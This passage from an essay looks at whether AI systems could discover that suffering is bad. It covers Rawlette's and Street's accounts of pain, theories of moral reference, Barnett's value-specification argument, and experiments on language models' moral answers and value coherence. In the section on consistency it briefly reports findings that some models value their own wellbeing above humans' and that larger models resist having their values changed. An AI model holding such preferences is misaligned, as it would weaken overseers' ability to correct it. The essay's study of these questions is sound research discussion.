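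Cases of asymbolia fit Rawlette's view well, because she locates the badness of pain in its unpleasantness and not in the sensation, but they also fit the views of her opponents. Christine Korsgaard points out that pain is less horrible when people stop fighting it, which is why it helps to lie down. Sharon Street holds that pain is bad because the creature that feels it unreflectively takes the sensation as a reason to make it stop. On Street's view asymbolia removes that attitude, whereas on Rawlette's it removes a feeling of badness.

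Rawlette defends her interpretation by arguing against three alternatives. She argues that the badness cannot be avoidance behaviour, because people sometimes pull away by reflex without feeling pain. It cannot be a plan to avoid pain, because newborn babies seem to feel pain before they can plan. It also cannot be a state of the body, because an injection of adrenaline can lead to either a good or a bad mood, depending on the situation.

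Rawlette also describes the work of Paul Brand, who made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who could not feel pain in their hands and feet. The sensors warned the patients when they were injuring themselves, but the patients carried on. Brand's team then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and the patients switched it off. Rawlette takes this as evidence that the brain needs a signal that motivates people by how it feels.

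This evidence makes it plausible that unpleasantness is more than a reflex, a plan or a rush of adrenaline. It does not rule out Street's view, because a newborn might have an unreflective attitude towards a sensation without being able to plan. Brand's patients disliked the painful signal, but both sides expect that. An AI studying all these cases could learn much about what makes people suffer and still be unable to tell whether Rawlette or Street was right.

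Animals that hated being injured left more descendants than those that didn't, so natural selection would have made people think of pain as bad whether or not anything is bad in itself. Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments conclude that such beliefs are not good evidence of moral truth. This is a serious problem if badness is something beyond the feeling of pain, because nothing would have made people's beliefs about it accurate.

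The debunking argument is a much smaller problem for Rawlette's first three steps. If badness is a felt quality, then natural selection produced creatures that really have that quality, and a woman in agony is not mistaken about feeling bad. But the argument does threaten the step from her pain to everyone's reasons. Among social animals, it helps to feel that anyone nearby ought to help, and a baby who screams as if everyone should care is more likely to get fed. So selection could explain why pain seems to give everyone reasons even if it doesn't.

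Finally, suppose the household AI has never felt anything. Rawlette says that people without any pleasant or unpleasant experiences might still desire and avoid things, but would have no idea what it meant for something to be bad in itself. If so, a reasoner without feelings could check that her step 3 follows from the first two premises, but could not check the first premise by looking inward, much as a colour-blind person cannot tell by looking whether a tomato is red.

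A colour-blind person can find out which tomatoes are red by asking other people or using an instrument. The AI could likewise learn which states people describe as bad, find out what those states have in common in the brain, and correctly identify suffering in someone it had never met. If Rawlette is right, it would then be identifying things that really are bad. However, people who agree about which tomatoes are red disagree about what they find when they examine their pain. Rawlette reports a quality that is bad in itself, while Street reports a sensation together with an attitude towards it. An AI that relied on their testimony would have to decide whom to believe, with no experience of its own to compare.

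Having feelings would not necessarily settle the matter for the AI either, since Rawlette and Street have presumably both felt pain and still disagree. An AI that could suffer would know what they were talking about and might come to agree with one of them. It would still need an argument to get from the badness of its own suffering to the badness of the woman's.

### From what moral words refer to

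An AI without feelings could instead study how people use the word "bad". Philosophers have theories about what makes a word refer to one thing and not another, and such a theory seems to offer a route from facts about language to moral conclusions. Hambly and Yeo (2025), in *Against metasemantics-first moral epistemology*, examine this route, starting with Richard Boyd's theory. Roughly, Boyd held that a word refers to whatever causes people's beliefs involving that word to become more accurate about it over time. Hambly and Yeo discuss the word "right", but the same argument would work for "bad":

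1. "Bad" refers to whatever property regulates people's use of the word in this way.
2. The property that does this is causing suffering.
3. So "*x* is bad" says that *x* causes suffering.
4. So "*x* is bad" is true exactly when *x* causes suffering.
5. So *x* is bad exactly when *x* causes suffering.

A formally specified agent could do all of this. The first premise is a theory of language and the second is a claim about causes, which the agent could investigate as it would any other. The last step relies only on the principle that a sentence such as "snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white. (Boyd himself suggested that "good" refers to a cluster of things that meet human needs, including friendship, health and control over one's own life, so the second premise could easily turn out differently.)

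Hambly and Yeo accept that the conclusion follows from the premises, but they give three reasons for denying that anyone could come to be justified in believing it this way.

One objection to Boyd's argument is that it conflicts with how people use moral words. People do not normally accept that a property matters morally until they have considered whether it does, for example by thinking about particular cases or weighing general principles against them. A theory of what moral words refer to should be consistent with this habit, but Boyd's argument omits the check. An AI might not share the habit, so it is less clear that the objection applies to its reasoning. But if it is to use "bad" as people do, it should presumably adopt their standards for applying the word.

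Another problem is circularity. Philosophers often support a theory of reference by showing that it makes people's ordinary judgements true, such as the judgement that giving to charity is right. If the AI accepts Boyd's theory on these grounds, it has assumed that some human moral judgements are true, so it can't use the theory to show that they are. Similarly, zoo visitors who conclude that an animal is a zebra because it looks like one can't use that conclusion to prove that it isn't a painted mule, because they assumed it wasn't when they trusted its appearance.

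The AI may also not need the theory of reference. If people's moral judgements are good evidence about what is bad, they support the conclusion directly, and the AI gains nothing by using them to support the theory and then using the theory to support the conclusion. Similarly, someone who sees a player kick a ball between two white posts has good evidence that a football match is going on. That evidence is just as good if the referee disallows the goal, so the belief that there is a match does not depend on the belief that there was a goal.

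Hambly and Yeo acknowledge that the charge of circularity applies only if Boyd's theory gets its support from moral judgements. An AI might instead accept the theory because it worked well for words like "water" and "gold", then apply it to "bad". That would avoid the circularity, but the AI would be assuming that moral words work like the names of substances, and it would still have skipped the check.

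Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offer another theory of reference, in which "right" refers to whatever property plays the role that ordinary moral thinking gives to rightness. If this means moral thinking as it is now, Hambly and Yeo think the argument has all the same problems. If it means moral thinking after long debate and reflection, the argument may avoid the first two. The AI would then have to predict the results of that reflection, as it would if its programmers had defined its goal in terms of that reflection.

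Laura and François Schroeter propose that "right" refers to whatever makes the best overall sense of a community's whole tradition of using the word. Sinhababu objects by imagining a community whose moral views are increasingly influenced by people opposed to equality. On the Schroeters' theory, "right" might end up referring to whatever protects the advantages of the rich. An AI that learned morality this way would then conclude that protecting those advantages was right. An AI that concluded only that people there call it right would be correct, and could still ask whether they were mistaken.

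Some philosophers include moral claims in their theories of what words refer to. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Robert Williams uses moral assumptions to explain why "wrong" seems to refer to the same thing even in societies with very different moral opinions. Pekka Väyrynen argues more generally that some theories about what moral words refer to carry commitments about what is right or wrong. An AI could validly derive moral conclusions from such a theory, but only after someone had given it a moral premise.

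Preston Werner's theory comes closest to giving the AI a method. In his view, "right" refers to the property that people's best ways of justifying beliefs about rightness would converge on, under good conditions and not by luck. His examples include intuition, rational insight and weighing principles against cases. Hambly and Yeo agree that this theory includes the check that Boyd's leaves out. To use it, though, the AI would have to weigh principles against cases itself, or predict what people who can do this would conclude.

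## What language models trained on human text show

Language models can already do part of what Werner's theory requires, because they have learned from a vast record of people weighing principles against cases. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a neural network to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing. This produces a base model, which continues any text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and can reason at length before replying.

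Language models get their concepts and goals differently from a formally specified agent. They learn what "pain" and "relief" mean from how people use the words, before anyone tries to give them a goal. Their developers then describe the values they want in ordinary language, using examples, ratings and written principles, instead of writing a utility function over states of the world. If the household AI contained a language model, it could suggest several reasons why the woman might refuse a tablet, even if it had never seen her refuse one.

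### Whether fluency supplies the missing specification

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that this fluency goes a long way towards solving the problem of specifying human values, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had considered hard. A specification here is a function that developers can consult and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. Barnett distinguishes this from an AI understanding human values, which can be no use to anyone else because the AI might lie or stay silent, and from an AI caring about doing what the function recommends.

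Barnett quotes a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room because the instruction leaves out everything else he cares about. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI. GPT-4, the leading model when Barnett wrote, usually did what its users meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate "human value function".

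Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping what the AI prefers, and that the complexity of human values matters because it makes the right preferences a small target. One commenter suggested that language models make the target much easier to describe, since a short piece of code can now have an AI ask GPT what is good. Another answered that a short piece of code could also have it phone a random stranger, which nobody would consider progress.

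As others pointed out, the stranger would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and use everything the AI knows. But these advantages don't make the model's judgement good enough for a powerful optimiser to rely on. Suppose the model wrongly rates one plan in a million as wonderful. An AI that considers ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such a plan. An AI that searches ten million plans will find about ten of them, and will probably choose one because of its high rating. Barnett accepts that a specification as good as human judgement could fail under extreme optimisation, and hopes that large numbers of human-level AIs with good values would help people deal with this.

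Barnett's narrow claim seems right for familiar situations. The household AI's designers no longer need to write a formula for why it is bad to frighten the woman with a lie about her spine. Barnett acknowledges that his argument leaves open whether the AI would care. Some commenters questioned how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Vojta Kovarik thought current models do care about people's preferences, but that the problem had always been to make powerful AIs care *robustly*, including in new situations and under much more optimisation.

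### Shared concepts and alien ones

Barnett's function is useful only if the model's concepts of "good" and "harm" roughly match people's. Before modern language models existed, Sotala gave a reason to expect this. If there is one best way to organise a certain kind of data for a certain task, learners that work very differently may still arrive at similar concepts.

His main evidence came from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. When researchers trained networks on simple language tasks, relationships between words showed up as consistent differences between the lists. In an invented example with only two dimensions, "man" might be (2, 1), "woman" (2, 5) and "king" (7, 1). The step from "man" to "woman" is (0, 4), and adding it to "king" gives (7, 5), roughly where the network would put "queen". Other networks learned to place pictures in the same space as words,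 and could put a picture of a cat near the word "cat" even if they had been trained on no pictures of cats.

Sotala anticipated the objection that these networks would naturally pick up human concepts because they learned from human sentences. This is a good objection to the idea that all learners converge, but it hardly matters for language models, which can copy the concepts from human text. In reply to a commenter, he added that brains and computers would converge only if the same organisation were best for both and evolution had brought the brain close to it. The commenter's best example was vision, where brains and artificial networks both begin by detecting edges. Sotala doubted that the brain was close to the best organisation for recent skills such as abstract mathematics. It is unclear whether moral concepts are more like vision or abstract mathematics.

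The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that an AI could write perfect English and still have alien concepts. They imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data and traffic records to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It may identify a cause that doesn't fit "disease", "violence" or any other human category. Similarly, an AI might use the words "Lucie is high risk" to express something that no human sentence expresses. It would then be hard to instruct the AI never to harm anyone, because it might have no concept of harm.

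Cappelen and Dever think people could still communicate with such an AI by finding a human concept close enough to the AI's, or by learning the AI's concept and inventing a word for it. To find out whether one of the AI's concepts could stand in for "harm", people could check whether facts about human flourishing determine what the concept applies to.

A slight mismatch might be harder to notice than a completely alien concept. Suppose the household AI's concept of pain covers only pain that the person minds. That concept would match the woman's own on every ordinary evening. But once the AI invented the drug that stops her from minding her pain, it would report that it had cured her, even though she would still be in pain by her own concept.

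Research on language models suggests that their moral concepts are fairly close to human ones in ordinary cases. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' internal activity on moral text with their activity on text about social norms. It tests the five concerns that psychology's moral foundations theory treats as basic: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each corresponds to a separate direction in the model's internal representations. These directions already exist in base models, and post-training changes them selectively.

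People can also get moral judgements out of base models without teaching them any. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) describes an algorithm that does this without human labels. It searches for the set of moral labels that are most consistent with one another, according to the model's own predictions. On two collections of moral questions, these labels were more accurate than the answers of ordinary chatbots, and models trained further on them did at least as well as models trained on human labels. Accuracy here means agreement with human judgements, so the experiment shows that base models have absorbed these judgements but doesn't test whether the judgements are true.

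### Asking models what matters

A model that has learned people's judgements can report that people think suffering is bad. Campolo expects good reasoners to conclude that suffering *is* bad, and has tried to find out whether current models reach that conclusion themselves. Between August 2025 and April 2026, he collected about 20 to 30 exchanges with free, publicly available models.

In a typical prompt, he asked the model to act as an intelligent, unbiased philosopher who reasons from first principles, questions every assumption and ignores popular opinion unless it is correct. He then asked what matters most. The models' answer was nearly always that suffering, wellbeing and consciousness matter. When the options were moral rules, virtue, reducing suffering and nothing at all, the answer tended to be reducing suffering.

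With Google's Gemini 3, Campolo had the model write the prompt itself. The prompt called for starting from the assumption that nothing is true, doubting intuition and social norms, and taking nihilism seriously. Given this prompt in a new chat, Gemini made conscious experience the basis of value. When Campolo asked for advice based on that conclusion, Gemini's suggestions included a plant-based diet and replacing GDP with a measure of wellbeing.

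The bare question "Does anything matter?" got bleaker answers. Grok 4 replied that nothing matters from a cosmic perspective, and that people have to decide for themselves what matters to them. Perplexity surveyed nihilism, existentialism and several other traditions before concluding that people can create meaning. Models also argued for nihilism at length when Campolo asked them to. Olmo chose "nothing matters" even after the long prompt, arguing that physics contains no values. When Campolo asked it in another chat to compare the best arguments on each side, it concluded in favour of reducing suffering and promoting human flourishing.

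### Why the models answer as they do

Post-training is an obvious possible explanation, since companies train their assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and saying that suffering matters sounds nicer than saying that nothing does. Campolo doubts that this is the main cause. He got much the same answers from a version of the model Mistral that will explain how to build a bomb, and from an "uncensored" Gemini. He also thinks that a strong bias towards niceness should have prevented the bleak answers to the bare question. These are reasonable points, but a model that no longer refuses requests has still learned from the same human writing.

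The prompts may also have steered the models, since asking for rational, impartial reasoning may lead them to write like utilitarian philosophers, or like people on internet forums who discuss how to do the most good. Perplexity, which searches the web, cited such sources. But Campolo reports that models gave similar answers when he asked them only to imagine being an observer of the universe, without mentioning reason or impartiality.

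Another possible explanation is that the models may be averaging all the moral philosophy in their training data. Campolo objects that Aristotle and Kant have probably inspired more commentary than anyone else, so an average should favour virtue or duty. When he asked models to answer as the average philosopher, they seemed to give more space to justice and virtue. He considers averaging the second most likely explanation, perhaps combined with some bias from the prompts. He thinks it more likely that the models understand a good deal about how the world works, including what suffering is, and reason their way to the conclusion.

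Campolo rejects several explanations because each fails to account for some of the answers, but they could be true together. Post-training teaches models to reason carefully about complex questions, a long prompt makes a question complex, and models learn from human writing that suffering is the one thing nearly every moral tradition considers bad. This would explain the bleak answers too, because a question like "Does anything matter?" is often followed by existentialist writing. Agreement between the models adds little evidence, since they all learned from much the same text.

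A moral sceptic could say instead that the models are not yet clever enough to see that nothing matters. It is becoming harder to believe that their reasoning in general is too weak. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the machine-checked proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. But even if a proof that suffering is bad were checked, somebody would still have to decide whether to accept its premises, as with Gewirth's argument.

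### How consistent the answers are

The answers changed with the wording of the question, which raises doubts about whether these models have stable values. A 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues suggested that they do, and that larger models have more coherent ones. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that a utility function fitted the choices well. According to the summary in *Institutional AI* (2026), some of these values were troubling: in some contexts the models valued their own wellbeing above that of humans, and larger models were more opposed to having their values changed.

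Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, use a harder test. Someone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. The researchers took 100 statements from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each. They then asked each model to choose between each of the seven versions and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. For example, a model that chooses the seven versions, from worst to best, 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% of the time fails because it chooses the fifth less often than the fourth.

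| Model | Sequences with no reversal, reasoning off | Sequences with no reversal, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average over all 16 set-ups was 59.5%. The models picked the better of two versions of the same statement about 97% of the time, but they often failed to apply this ranking when they compared the versions with something else. The largest GPT model was less consistent than the middle one, which suggests that coherence doesn't simply grow with size. Reasoning helped in most cases, though not for GLM-4.5. Models were most consistent about life and species and least consistent about religion and personal freedom, subjects on which the writers of their training text disagree.

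These scores can understate coherence, because a single small dip counts as a failure even though the general trend was usually upwards. They can also overstate it, because a model that hardly responds to the improvements can pass with a flat sequence, which contains no reversal. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score but also unusually flat sequences, so some of its apparent coherence may come from responding little to the improvements.

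In the study's one base model, an early version of GLM-4.5, only 10.1% of sequences had no reversals, but the overall upward trend was as clear as in nearly any other model. Ajayi and colleagues read this model's preferences from the exact probabilities it gave to each answer, whereas they counted the other models' choices. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so they reveal tiny dips that counting would hide. The low percentage is therefore weak evidence that values become coherent only in post-training.

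### How further training shifts moral stances

An experiment by Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) suggests that a small amount of new text containing no new arguments can change a model's moral views. If the model had reasoned its way to those views from how the world works, such text should not change them much. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 2,700 artificial documents such as policy memos and research abstracts. The documents described organisations that considered animal welfare and got better results, but contained no instructions to care about animals.

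After training on the documents, the model scored 76.8% on a test of reasoning about harm to animals. A version trained on a similar number of sample questions and answers scored 40.4%. The model trained on documents also became more compassionate towards humans, though the documents did not mention them. The comparison is not quite fair, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the sample answers, and another language model did the scoring.

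Ordinary training then gradually removed the advantage. After 2,500 examples of general instruction-following, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 both were about 52%. In a later experiment by the same group, two base models tended to favour animals in their answers before any further training. Training one of them on short passages usually weakened this tendency, even when the passages were written to support animal welfare. The researchers suspect that training on a narrow topic displaces some of what the model learned from much more varied text.

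These models are small, and what larger models have learned may be harder to change. Still, the results fit the view that models get their moral stances largely from associations in text.

### A model that has not read the answer

A model that had never read any ethics would give the most informative evidence about whether models can reason independently about values. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary model would say that suffering matters with probability 95% if it reasoned independently and 90% if it only echoed its training text. Its answer would multiply the odds in favour of independent reasoning by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Now suppose that a model trained without ethical text would give the same answer with probability 80% if it reasoned independently and 10% otherwise. Its answer would multiply the odds by 8.

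In 2026 Campolo proposed a training procedure that could include this test:

1. Developers start with a base model, either an ordinary one or a new one whose training text leaves out ethical philosophy and politics.
2. They train it to solve problems by reasoning, from everyday puzzles to difficult science, but give it no ethical dilemmas and do not teach it to be a nice assistant.
3. They ask it for the best arguments that some things matter and the best arguments that good and bad are human inventions. It compares them, decides how to act and proposes a change to itself that reflects its whole line of reasoning as well as the conclusion.
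4. If the change seems sensible, they make it, and they repeat the process until further changes make little difference.

Campolo has tried only the third step, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had already been through Anthropic's moral training. Claude concluded that suffering is bad because of how it feels, and that acting on this belief is safer for anyone who is unsure. As its change, it wrote a long prompt instructing a model to reason carefully about what matters and stay open to being wrong. Claude also warned that a prompt could not override a model's training.

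Claude's argument is close to Rawlette's and has the same weak point. Claude acknowledged that it had not shown that what is bad for the sufferer gives anyone else a reason to act. It also noted that people's confidence in introspection might be an illusion produced by evolution. Claude summarised the debate competently, but the debate is in its training text, so the exchange shows little about what a model would conclude without that text. Campolo challenges sceptics to argue a model out of its conclusion, but admits that some models might switch positions depending on the wording, because they tend to agree with their users.

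Leaving out philosophy books would not remove ethics from the training text. Novels, news reports and medical advice are full of words like "cruel" and "unfortunately", and a model could learn from them that people treat pain as bad. If developers removed all such language, a model that still concluded that suffering is bad would be impressive, but one that did not might only lack the words to understand the question.

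Restricting a model's training text is at least practical. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model trained only on text published before 1931. The model's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, gives its training text as 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The page also offers a second model of the same design, trained the same amount on modern text. Some later knowledge still got into talkie. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable*, it identified Franklin D. Roosevelt as president from 1933.

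Talkie's training text included plenty of ethics, and its makers trained it to answer questions partly from etiquette manuals, so it cannot provide the test Campolo needs. It could help with his question of whether an AI built in 1500 would have recognised that witch hunts were wrong. Researchers could ask talkie and its twin about practices that were respectable in 1930 and are not now, such as the forced sterilisation of disabled people. If talkie reasoned about the suffering involved and concluded that such a practice was wrong, while the writers in its training data mostly approved, its answer would be hard to explain as repetition of what they wrote.

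Soares suggested a related test in his discussion with Barnett. He would train a model only on text from before 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to produce anything like Christiano's definition, in which the machine's goal refers to what a person would conclude after reflection. Soares thought a model that did so without having read the idea would have worked out independently how hard it is to state directly what is worth pursuing.
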